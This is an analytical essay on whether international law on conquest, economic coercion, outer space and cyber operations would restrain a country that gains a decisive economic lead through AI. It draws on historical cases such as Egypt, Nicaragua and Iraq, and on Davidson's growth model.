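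Inside Europe, nationalism weakened the rule. A government could justify moving a border by saying it was uniting a nation, and the new Kingdom of Italy held a plebiscite each time it annexed territory. Europeans did not regard colonised peoples as nations, so they could not use this justification to take one another's colonies.

Colonial powers may have left one another's colonies alone simply because Europe was unusually peaceful after 1815. Goettlich replies that they did fight one another in Europe, including in the Crimean War of 1853–56, without conquering colonies. He concedes that no two states went to war while they were active colonial rivals, and that some colonies would probably have been conquered if they had. Empires could also expand more easily by attacking peoples with weaker armies, which gave them less reason to fight one another. The restraint ended in the First World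 War, when the Allies captured Germany's colonies. Belgium at first ordered its colonial troops not to attack neighbouring German colonies, even though Germany was invading Belgium.

The Ottoman Empire received much less protection. The great powers promised in 1856 to respect its territorial integrity, but European states kept taking its land, and Italy conquered Tripolitania, in today's Libya, in 1911. European empires respected the colonies of Belgium, a small country, so military strength does not explain the difference. Goettlich's explanation is that Europeans did not accept the Ottoman Empire as a "civilised" power, largely because it was Muslim.

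A rule against conquest can stop a group of states from conquering one another while leaving outsiders exposed. It may even make outsiders less safe, since members who trust one another can send more soldiers elsewhere. According to Goettlich, cooperation between European empires helped make nineteenth-century colonialism possible. At Fashoda, Britain treated the French as trespassers on land that it claimed by conquest from the Sudanese.

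The rule since 1945 covers every state, so far fewer groups fall outside its protection. According to PRIO's summary of his research, Lemke found that unrecognised territorial groups also became safer after 1945. This suggests that the modern rule does not expose outsiders in the way the old one did. But a state that is safe from annexation can still lose control of its own affairs.

### Informal empire in Egypt

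Historians use the term "informal empire" for control over a country that keeps its own government. Britain favoured it for much of the nineteenth century because supporters of free trade thought that commerce could bring influence more cheaply than conquest. In 1824, after Latin America had broken away from Spain, the British foreign secretary George Canning wrote of the region that "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English".

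Egypt shows how informal control could develop. It was legally an Ottoman province but had its own hereditary ruler, later called the khedive. A trade treaty that Britain signed with the Ottomans in 1838 capped import duties and banned the state monopolies that had financed Egypt's government. Older treaties exempted Europeans from most local courts and taxes. The khedive Ismail, who came to power in 1863, borrowed heavily in Europe to pay for railways, canals and palaces. In 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal to the British government for £4 million. By the next year Egypt owed about £90 million and could not pay.

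Europeans then gained control of Egypt's money. Under pressure from his creditors, Ismail set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission of European officials who collected revenue for the creditors. British and French officials supervised the budget, and in 1878 one from each country joined the cabinet. Ismail dismissed the two ministers in 1879, and within months European governments had persuaded the Ottoman sultan to depose him. A law of 1880 reserved about half of Egypt's revenue for its creditors.

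This arrangement worked until Egyptian army officers led by Ahmed Urabi challenged the khedive and his European backers. Britain's influence had begun with trade and debt, but it now needed an army to keep that influence, and it invaded in 1882. From 1883 to 1907 its consul-general, Evelyn Baring, directed Egypt's government, although he was formally only a diplomat. Egypt remained an Ottoman province in law until 1914, when Britain declared a protectorate. Britain never annexed Egypt, so a ban on annexation alone would have changed little.

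### Replacing governments instead of moving borders

Fazal argues that after 1945 states interfered in one another's affairs without trying to redraw borders. When Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, it installed a government of its choice but claimed no territory except some disputed islands. Goettlich cites Fazal's book for the stronger claim that the ban on annexation encouraged states such as the United States to pursue regime change.

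Fazal describes other side effects of the ban. Rulers who did not fear losing territory had less need for an effective army or state. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself. Instead of seizing land from weak states, foreign governments also prolonged their civil wars, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s.

The United States and the Soviet Union often used force abroad during the Cold War, but Brunk and Hakimi suggest that they may no longer have needed to annex territory because economic domination or regime change served their interests. If so, the strongest states gave up little by obeying the ban, and their obedience is weak evidence that it could restrain a state that badly wanted land.

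Regime change has been common. The political scientist Alexander Downes counts about 120 leaders whom other states forced out between 1816 and 2011, according to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*, and the United States forced out nearly a third of them. The count excludes failed attempts. In *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, Downes and O'Rourke report that the United States made 64 covert attempts at regime change during the Cold War. When it backed foreign dissidents, they toppled the target government only about a tenth of the time.

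These totals do not show that regime change replaced conquest. States removed foreign rulers long before 1945. France tried to install an Austrian archduke as emperor of Mexico in the 1860s, and the United States forced a change of government in Nicaragua in 1909–10. Fazal also notes that the United States had no clear ambition for more territory by the time Woodrow Wilson took office in 1913, so its later interventions may not have replaced annexations it would otherwise have made.

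The Soviet Union fits the idea better. In 1940 it used threats of invasion to replace the governments of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and it annexed all three within weeks. In Hungary in 1956 it replaced the government but did not annex the country.

International law may have done more to make states hide their interventions than to prevent them. The encyclopaedia article *Regime change* reports an argument by the political scientist Michael Poznansky that covert operations became more common after international law codified non-intervention, because governments wanted to hide their violations.

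### How well does regime change work?

Regime change often fails to give the intervening state lasting control. Downes and O'Rourke report that nearly half of the leaders installed by foreign states later lost power by force. In an earlier paper, *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), they found that regime change damaged relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improved them. A new leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and the local population, and what pleases one often angers the other.

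Many target countries also fall into civil war. Al Majalla reports Downes's finding that a third of forced regime changes led to civil war within ten years. E-International Relations cites a study by Peic and Reiter, which found that regime change after a war between states made civil war eight times as likely. A PRIO note on Downes's book says that trouble is especially likely when the intervener replaces only the leader, without building new institutions or restoring an earlier regime, and when the defeated army disintegrates.

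Some of this violence would probably have happened anyway, because governments tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable. According to research summarised by the Belfer Center, a Harvard institute, imposed regime change leads to democracy only where social and economic conditions already favour it, and the weak and poor states most vulnerable to intervention usually lack those conditions. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies and American allies after 1945, but both were industrialised countries with some experience of elected government.

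### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq shows how much power a state can take without annexing territory. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Goettlich calls the result "conquest (but not annexation)" and argues that separating conquest from annexation was central to how the United States justified the war. Before invading, the United States promised to respect Iraq's territorial integrity. In May, the UN Security Council reaffirmed Iraq's territorial integrity in the same resolution that recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers.

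In the first year of the occupation, the American-run authority in Iraq disbanded the army, barred senior members of the former ruling party from public jobs and opened most of the economy outside oil to full foreign ownership. Annexation would have given the United States little more power to remake the state during that year.

Annexing Iraq would have made a difference later. Some soldiers from Iraq's scattered army joined an insurgency, and the United States could not control the country even with more than 150,000 troops. Elections in 2005 brought to power Shia parties, some with close ties to Iran, America's main rival in the region. In 2008 Iraq's government negotiated an agreement that required American forces to leave by the end of 2011. The United States later sought to keep some troops there, but Iraqi politicians would not grant them legal immunity, and they left on schedule. American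 troops returned in 2014 after Iraq asked for help against the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of the country. Iraq could set such terms because it was still a state in law, with a government that other countries recognised.

### What legal independence preserves

The end of the Soviet bloc is the best evidence that a dominated state benefits from keeping its legal independence. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia spent four decades under communist governments that Moscow kept in power, invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to do so. But the three countries kept their borders, ministries, armies and seats at the United Nations. When Mikhail Gorbachev made clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would no longer rescue those governments, all three countries replaced them within months. Because each was already a recognised state, none had to found a new one or seek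 recognition. By mid-1991, Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved.

Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed, had a harder time. It declared independence in March 1990, and Moscow responded with an economic blockade. In January 1991, Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. The Soviet Union accepted Lithuania's independence only in September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow. Gorbachev could let Hungary go without breaking up his own country, but not Lithuania. Lithuania had one advantage over other Soviet republics, because the United States and many other countries had never recognised its annexation.

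France ruled Morocco and Tunisia as protectorates, which kept their own monarchs and a separate legal identity, and both became independent in 1956. But France treated Algeria as part of its own territory and fought a war there from 1954 to 1962 that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Algeria's legal status only partly explains the war, since about a million European settlers lived there and strongly opposed independence.

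Legal independence did not protect Hungary in 1956 or cause the Soviet retreat in 1989, but it made recovery quicker and less bloody once the retreat began. In each of these cases, the dominant state had weakened or decided that staying was not worthwhile before it withdrew, and an AI leader whose advantage kept growing might never have reason to withdraw.

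## Would economic domination by an AI leader break the rules?

Britain eventually needed an army to control Egypt, but an AI leader that produced most of the world's output might be able to control other countries without one. International law sets no limit on how rich a country may become, and it leaves governments wide freedom to put economic pressure on one another. The rules most likely to apply to an AI leader come from trade treaties, the right of self-determination and the rule against coercion, whose limits are unsettled.

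### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. If so, he argues, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone and "without breaking any international norms". He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

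The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio will hold if both keep growing exponentially at the same rate. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could then turn its output directly into more workers, namely AI systems and robots. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one.

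The simplest equation for this is dY/dt = kY², where Y is output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then kY, so it doubles whenever the economy doubles. For an economy that starts at Y₀, the solution is the formula Davidson uses:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose a leader starts with an output of 60 and a follower with 40, and k is 1/6000. At t = 80, the leader's output is 60 / (1 − 0.8) = 300, and the follower's is 40 / (1 − 0.533), or about 86.

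| Time t | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2% |
| 80 | 300 | 86 | 78% | 5% |
| 95 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 20% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 100% |

The leader's share rises by only seven percentage points in the first half of the period. Nearly all the rest of the gap appears near the end, when the leader's growth rate has reached 100% and the follower's is still about 2%. At t = 100 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the model applies only until physical limits slow growth.

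The argument also holds if growth is finite. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both later reached a stage where output doubled every two years, that 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other's.

Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. One common reason is that tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do quickly, would hold back everything else. If growth sped up for a while and then settled at the same steady rate everywhere, each country's share of the world economy would stop changing.

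### What could hold the leader back

Trade is the first difficulty, because countries that trade freely share in one another's growth. Davidson therefore treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the same AI at the same time, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country that wants to outgrow all the others needs more than half of world output before it stops trading with them.

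Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take a country past that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. But a country that starts at 1% has far more room to multiply its share than one that starts at 25%, and Britain never produced close to half of the world's output even though it industrialised first. A bloc is a more plausible candidate, since by Davidson's figures the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

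No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and on many other specialised suppliers around the world. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But he argues that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and would soon recover if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get a deal that preserved its lead.

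He finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and the companies would resist. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI systems would earn the most by directing production in places like Germany. The first generation of advanced robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

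Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop them, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single country has a government to keep its regions from splitting off.

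He tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether either would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

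In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that Davidson worries too much about copying. Engineers reverse-engineer foreign products at human speed, so if the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. The critic added that leaks would dwindle once AI systems did the secret work and few people knew the details. Davidson answered that followers would have capable AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

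Their disagreement came down to how far behind the followers' AI would be and how quickly factories could multiply. Davidson granted that a six-month gap during an intelligence explosion might make copying too slow. But he expected the followers to get comparable AI once software progress levelled off, which would give them time to catch up if building up industry took many more years. The critic expected the industrial boom to overlap with the software boom, so the leader would own most of the useful machinery by the time the followers had comparable AI. There is no evidence yet on how fast robots could build more robots, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

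Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that wealth does not amount to domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but replied that an enormous economic lead would eventually give the leader the technology to remove a rival's ability to strike back. That reply weakens his claim about norms. Unless the leader relied entirely on defences such as missile interceptors, it would have to attack its rivals' nuclear forces, and Article 2(4) plainly forbids that.

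### Why "force" means armed force

The UN Charter's main prohibition, Article 2(4), would cover a leader's economic power only if "force" included economic pressure. Brazil proposed extending the article to economic pressure at the San Francisco conference in 1945, but the other delegations rejected the proposal. Lawyers often cite that rejection as proof that "force" means armed force.

Newly independent and non-aligned states tried to reopen the question in the 1960s. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (1964) covers a committee session in Mexico City where Ghana, India and Yugoslavia proposed that economic or other pressure should count as force if it threatened a state's territorial integrity or political independence.

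Yugoslavia's delegate argued that the 1945 vote did not settle the meaning of "force" in the Charter. He said Brazil had tried to add a ban on intervention to the ban on force, and that the drafters rejected this but kept the word "force" when they could have written "armed force". He added that economic pressure on weak states had multiplied since 1945, and that the Charter should keep protecting their independence from it.

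Australia's delegate, Kenneth Bailey, replied that the wishes of new members could not change what the Charter had meant in 1945. Article 44 also refers to using force, and there the phrase can only mean military action. He also asked who would decide whether a particular economic policy had the forbidden effect. Yugoslavia answered that the victim should judge first and UN bodies afterwards, which would have let almost any government call an unwelcome tariff a use of force.

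The rest of the Charter offers some support for both readings. In its preamble, the United Nations (1945) resolved that "armed force shall not be used, save in the common interest". This suggests that the drafters were thinking of armed force, but it also shows that they could write "armed" when they wanted to. The Security Council's powers support the narrow reading more clearly. An early United Nations yearbook lists the interruption of economic relations among the "measures not involving the use of armed force" that the Council may order.

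The most practical objection came from Guatemala, Mexico and Sweden, which feared that treating economic pressure as force would make normal relations between states impossible and stretch the right of self-defence. Yugoslavia thought Article 51 too clear to be misread, since it requires an armed attack. But governments do stretch the right of self-defence. A state that lost access to advanced chips would find it easier to justify bombing the supplier if lawyers had already agreed that an export ban was force.

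The narrow reading largely prevailed. The committee's report to the United Nations listed proposals on economic coercion under both intervention and force, and the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 put economic coercion under intervention. In 1974 the General Assembly defined aggression as the use of armed force. That definition covers only the gravest uses of force, so it does not strictly settle what Article 2(4) means. The definition's list of aggressive acts includes blockading another state's ports, which requires warships. A government that merely forbids its own companies to trade with another state does not commit aggression, even if that state loses the same goods as it would in a blockade.

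Some governments never accepted this outcome. In 1976, Cuba's delegate told a United Nations committee that the use of force was not confined to soldiers and weapons and that other methods might be more dangerous.

### The embargo on Nicaragua

Even if economic pressure is not force, it might still be unlawful intervention. Nicaragua argued this before the International Court of Justice (1986) in its case against the United States, alongside its complaints about mines and rebels. The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua, opposed loans to it from international lenders, cut the quota for imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, banned all trade with the country.

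Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation of the rule against intervention. The Court disagreed in a single sentence, saying it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of that rule in customary law.

The ruling is important because the other facts were so favourable to Nicaragua. The Court had just found that the United States was trying to coerce Nicaragua over choices it was free to make, and that supporting the contras for this purpose was unlawful. The trade ban was part of the same campaign. If a total embargo by a far larger neighbour did not break the rule, an AI leader could expect to apply considerable economic pressure without breaking it. But the Court gave no reasons, and it limited its ruling to the measures Nicaragua had challenged, leaving open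 whether harsher pressure could break the rule.

Nicaragua could also still trade with Western Europe, Canada and the Soviet bloc. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations ran on one foreign company's AI might have no alternative supplier. That difference would give a future court a reason to distinguish the 1986 ruling, though the ruling does not require it to.

Nicaragua did win on other grounds. The judges held by twelve votes to three that the embargo violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The United States had promised Nicaragua access to trade, and a total ban defeated the purpose of that promise.

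A treaty of this kind protects a weaker state only while the stronger one remains bound by it. When the United States announced the embargo, it gave notice the same day that it was ending the 1956 treaty. In 2018, the Court applied a similar treaty from 1955 and ordered the United States to ease some sanctions on Iran. The United States announced within hours that it was withdrawing from that treaty. An AI leader could also withdraw from any treaty that allowed it to.

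### Agreements signed under pressure

A leader might use its economic power to make other countries sign treaties as well as obey it. It could offer a poor country access to advanced AI in return for a treaty granting the leader military bases, control over minerals or a veto on the country's own AI research. Whether such a treaty would bind the country depends on how the leader obtained it.

The Vienna Convention's rule that unlawful force makes a treaty void does not mention economic pressure. During negotiations in 1968 and 1969, nineteen states, mostly in Africa and Asia, proposed adding economic and political pressure to the rule. Western governments objected that almost any government that regretted a bargain could then claim it had signed out of economic need. The nineteen states did not press for a vote, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military,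 political and economic pressure in the making of treaties. The declaration does not affect whether a treaty is valid.

The Western objection has some merit, since poor countries also need lenders and investors to trust that they will honor their agreements. But the result strongly favors an AI leader, because a treaty that a country signs to avoid economic ruin is probably binding, even though one signed under threat of force is void.

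### Who complains about economic coercion?

Developing states have continued to argue for a stricter rule. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with most of the opposition coming from rich countries. The Charter repeats the ban on using economic measures to make another state subordinate its sovereign rights. Since 1992 the Assembly has voted every year against the American embargo on Cuba. The vote in October 2025 was 165 to 7, compared with 187 to 2 the year before.

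These votes are weaker evidence of binding law than they seem from the numbers alone. Many governments that condemn the Cuban embargo impose sanctions of their own, and European governments object mainly to American penalties on European companies that trade with Cuba. Customary law depends on what states do as well as how they vote, and states routinely put economic pressure on one another.

Which states complain of economic coercion also depends on the circumstances. In 1973, Arab oil producers cut off sales to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel. The American lawyers Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein argued that the embargo was unlawful coercion, relying partly on the 1970 Declaration that Western states had deliberately kept weak. Ibrahim Shihata, a lawyer at Kuwait's development fund, replied that the law left producers free to choose their customers.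 No court ruled on the question.

Rich countries have recently begun to complain about economic coercion again. In 2021 China blocked imports from Lithuania after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. Partly in response, the European Union adopted a regulation in 2023 that defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the Union or a member state change a policy. The regulation lets the Union retaliate with tariffs and limits on investment.

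American tariffs provide recent examples of the dispute. In January 2025, Donald Trump threatened Colombia with tariffs of up to 50% for turning back military aircraft carrying deported migrants, and Colombia gave way within a day. That July he announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded that Brazil end the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. A criminal trial is clearly a matter that a state may decide for itself. It is less clear whether the tariff was coercive enough to be unlawful, and the 1986 judgment favours the United States. Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and in November the United States dropped the extra tariff on coffee, beef and other foods.

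Brazil could resist because it had other customers. As an AI leader outgrew everyone else, other countries would have fewer alternatives, and more governments might come to favour the stricter rule that developing states wanted in 1964. But a rule of customary international law needs wide acceptance, and a leader that produced most of the world's output would have the most to lose from the stricter rule.

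### Growing, refusing, bargaining and buying

An AI leader that simply grew faster than everyone else would break none of the rules on force, annexation or intervention, because it would make no demands and use no coercion. Environmental law might matter more. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and a leader that multiplied its factories and power stations a hundredfold could easily breach it. That would make some of its methods of growth unlawful, but not the resulting dominance.

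Davidson says that growth alone is probably not enough for economic domination, and that the leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading. Customary law lets it refuse to sell. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court said that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other obligation requires it.

Most states do have such a treaty, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid bans on exports, but the rules make an exception for essential security interests. The United States relied on that exception after it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and China filed a complaint that December. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review how governments use the exception, but the United States rejects this. A government that loses before a panel can also stall the case by appealing, because the appellate body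 has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Even a successful complaint leads only to permission to retaliate, and retaliation by a small economy would hardly hurt a leader many times its size.

Bargaining over access to AI is legally riskier for the leader because it ties economic pressure to a particular demand. If the leader told a country to change its foreign policy or lose access, the main legal question would be whether this was coercion. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes coercion by extortion, in which one state threatens to harm another unless it gives in, from coercion that removes the victim's control over its own affairs. A threat to withdraw AI that a country already depends on looks like extortion.

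An offer of new access on the same terms is harder to condemn. Lenders and allies often attach political conditions to their help, and the European Union requires candidate countries to rewrite much of their law before they can join. A leader would therefore do better to attach its conditions before a country came to depend on its AI. It could offer cheap AI under a contract that lapsed if the country changed its policies, and years later that clause would have the same effect as a threat to cut off access.

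Buying territory is lawful in principle. The United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803, Alaska from Russia in 1867 and what are now the US Virgin Islands from Denmark in 1917. The ban on annexation does not rule out a genuine sale, though Brunk and Hakimi's proposal to extend it to other kinds of coercion would prohibit some forced sales.

Self-determination is the more serious obstacle today. In 1916, Danish voters approved the sale of the islands in a referendum that excluded the islanders. A government could not lawfully sell an inhabited territory that way now, because its people have a right to decide its political status. Denmark's law on Greenland's self-government expressly recognises the Greenlanders as a people with that right.

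A very rich leader could try to buy the people's consent as well. Offering $1 million to each of Greenland's inhabitants would cost less than $60 billion, about 0.2% of annual US GDP. After the kind of growth Davidson describes, the cost would be trivial. The law does not expressly forbid paying a whole people to vote to join another country, although a vote that followed threats could be challenged. If Denmark had agreed to sell Greenland after Trump's threats in January 2026, the threat of force could have voided the treaty, but the threat of tariffs alone probably would not have.

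The leader could also buy land, ports and companies without buying sovereignty, as Britain did with its shares in the Suez Canal. The host country could still tax that property, regulate it or nationalise it in return for compensation. In the online discussion, Davidson similarly argued that Germany could tax the output of American robots in German factories. His critic answered that European colonists had also built factories and railways on other people's land. The host country's legal authority over foreign property would help it little if its government did not dare to use it.

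### Resources that nobody owns

Even a leader that had outgrown everyone else might not stay ahead. Its growth would slow as it approached the limits of what technology can do, and the followers would eventually reach the same limits. Davidson argues that the leader could stay ahead by taking resources that belong to nobody, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

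Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead, and it uses that lead to take 90% of the solar system's energy. When other countries later match its technology, they will still have only a tenth of the energy, and its lead in resources will be permanent.

Davidson also considers whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take more than 90% of these resources because the first to arrive would get nearly everything, but he doesn't answer the question. Other Forethought researchers gave rough odds for growth in space, which favoured a lead that others could catch up with. This is a reason not to assume by default that a lead would be permanent.

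Seizing the solar system would not be conquest, since no state owns any of it. The main restriction is Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. It bars "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". A leader could not lawfully declare the Moon or an asteroid its territory, no matter how long the leader had been there.

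The treaty does not specify whether a state or company may dig up minerals and keep them without owning the ground. The United States believes they may, and in 2015 it passed a law giving its citizens rights to the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space that more than fifty countries have signed. The accords also state that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. Supporters compare extraction to fishing on the high seas, where a boat may keep its catch although nobody owns the water.

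Critics reply that mining differs from fishing because it uses up the place itself, so a company that removed an entire asteroid would in effect have appropriated it. They also point to Article I, under which states must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. It called the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and required states to set up an international regime once mining became feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

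Small-scale mining in space is probably lawful, because the treaty encourages the use of space and use normally consumes something. The comparison with fishing becomes less convincing as the scale grows. One boat leaves plenty of fish for others, but if a fleet took nearly all of them, the right to fish would be of little use to anyone else.

The treaty is even harder to apply to sunlight, since a leader could collect it without touching a celestial body. Satellites remain the property of whoever launched them, and placing one in orbit does not amount to claiming the orbit. But enough solar collectors could absorb most of the sun's output and leave little for anyone who came later. No similar case has arisen, but a court could call that appropriation "by means of use", or at least a failure to show the due regard for other states' interests that Article IX requires.

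A leader could also withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice. Most lawyers think Article II has become customary law and would still bind the leader, but customary law would leave the same doubts about extraction. Recent US policy on deep-seabed mining suggests how a powerful state might handle those doubts. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats minerals on the deep seabed as common property under an international authority. The United States never joined the Convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up licences for mining there under American law.

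## Would disabling other states by cyber operations count as a use of force?

On the most widely held view, a cyber operation is a use of force if it does about as much harm as a physical attack that would count as one. A state that hacked a power station and made it explode would break Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, just as if it had bombed the station. It is much less clear whether a state would break it by switching off an army's missiles, or by spending ten years inside a government's networks, without damaging anything. An AI leader that wanted to control other states would therefore have good reason to prefer operations that cause no damage.

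### The scale and effects test

The best-known version of this test is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), under which a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a physical operation that counts as force. About twenty international lawyers wrote the manual at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, to restate how existing law applies to cyber operations. It does not bind any state, but many governments have borrowed from it.

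The phrase comes from the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice used it to separate armed attacks from lesser incidents. The manual's experts also applied it to the lower threshold of force. The Dutch government saw no reason not to do the same, according to its position in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database. In its view, the effect of an operation matters, not how a state achieves it. The Court had similarly advised in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses.

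The test relies on knowing which physical operations count as force, but the Charter does not define force. The experts therefore listed eight factors that governments would probably weigh. Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who directed the project, had proposed most of them years earlier. The table applies the factors to two cases. The first is Stuxnet, malware that broke machines at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. In the second, an imaginary state keeps hidden access to another government's networks.

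| Factor | What it asks | Stuxnet | Hidden access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did the operation do? | It broke about 1,000 machines | None that anyone can see |
| Immediacy | How soon did the effects appear? | Over months | Perhaps never |
| Directness | How few steps lay between the operation and the harm? | Few: the code itself made the machines fail | There is no harm to trace |
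| Invasiveness | How secure were the systems it entered? | Very secure | Very secure |
| Measurability | Can anyone count the effects? | Yes, roughly | Hardly |
| Military character | Was it tied to military activity? | Disputed | Depends on the network |
| State involvement | How closely was a state involved? | Probably very closely | Very closely |
| Presumptive legality | Does the law generally allow this kind of act? | No | Many lawyers think so, because it resembles spying |

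Severity matters most of the eight factors in Schmitt's analysis. As the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* summarises the analysis, physical harm to people or property is enough on its own to make an operation a use of force, while minor inconvenience never is. The other seven factors therefore matter mainly when there is no physical harm. Some of them then make it harder for the victim to show that force was used. For example, harm that nobody can quantify counts for less, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that damage from cyber operations is often hard to quantify.

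### From armed attack down to breach of sovereignty

A cyber operation can break any of four rules, some more serious than others, and the victim's lawful responses depend on which one it breaks. The victim may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. It may respond to lesser breaches with countermeasures, which are non-violent acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting the attacker's servers.

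Britain and France both accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack. British ministers have given examples such as interfering with a nuclear reactor and causing widespread loss of life. France also includes operations that cause considerable economic damage or paralyse large parts of the country's activity. The United States thinks any unlawful use of force entitles the victim to defend itself, so it does not set a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force.

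*International law*, a study of recent UN talks by Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), reports that Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution about applying self-defence to cyber operations. The three governments said there was no agreement that a cyber operation could be an armed attack, and that treating one as such could turn cyberspace into a theatre of war.

States that accept the scale and effects test mostly illustrate it with physical disasters. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as force. His examples, which the Congressional Research Service lists, were a nuclear meltdown, a flood from an opened dam and plane crashes caused by interference with air traffic control. But France does not rule out that an operation with no physical effects could be force, and the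 Netherlands says the same about one with very serious financial or economic effects.

An operation too mild to count as a use of force can still be prohibited intervention if it coerces a state on a matter that state may decide for itself. Britain relies heavily on this rule. In 2022 its attorney general, Suella Braverman, said the rule protects energy supply, medical care, economic stability and democratic processes, and that disabling hospital computers could break it. In the UN talks, Singapore and Estonia said that interfering with elections might also break it, though lawyers disagree about when propaganda does.

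States disagree most sharply over sovereignty. Britain says that sovereignty is a principle from which other rules follow, and that a state which enters another's computers without coercion or force breaks no separate rule of sovereignty. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, set out this view in 2018. France took the opposite position a year later, saying that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach French sovereignty, even if it does no damage.

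Far more states agree with France that sovereignty is a binding rule. Gronke and Steinbrecher name Austria, Brazil, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland among them. The African Union, which has 55 members, declared in 2024 that it is unlawful for a state to access computer infrastructure on another's territory without authorisation, however little harm this causes. The Tallinn experts agreed that an operation breaches sovereignty if it causes physical damage or interferes with the functions of government, but they were divided over milder intrusions.

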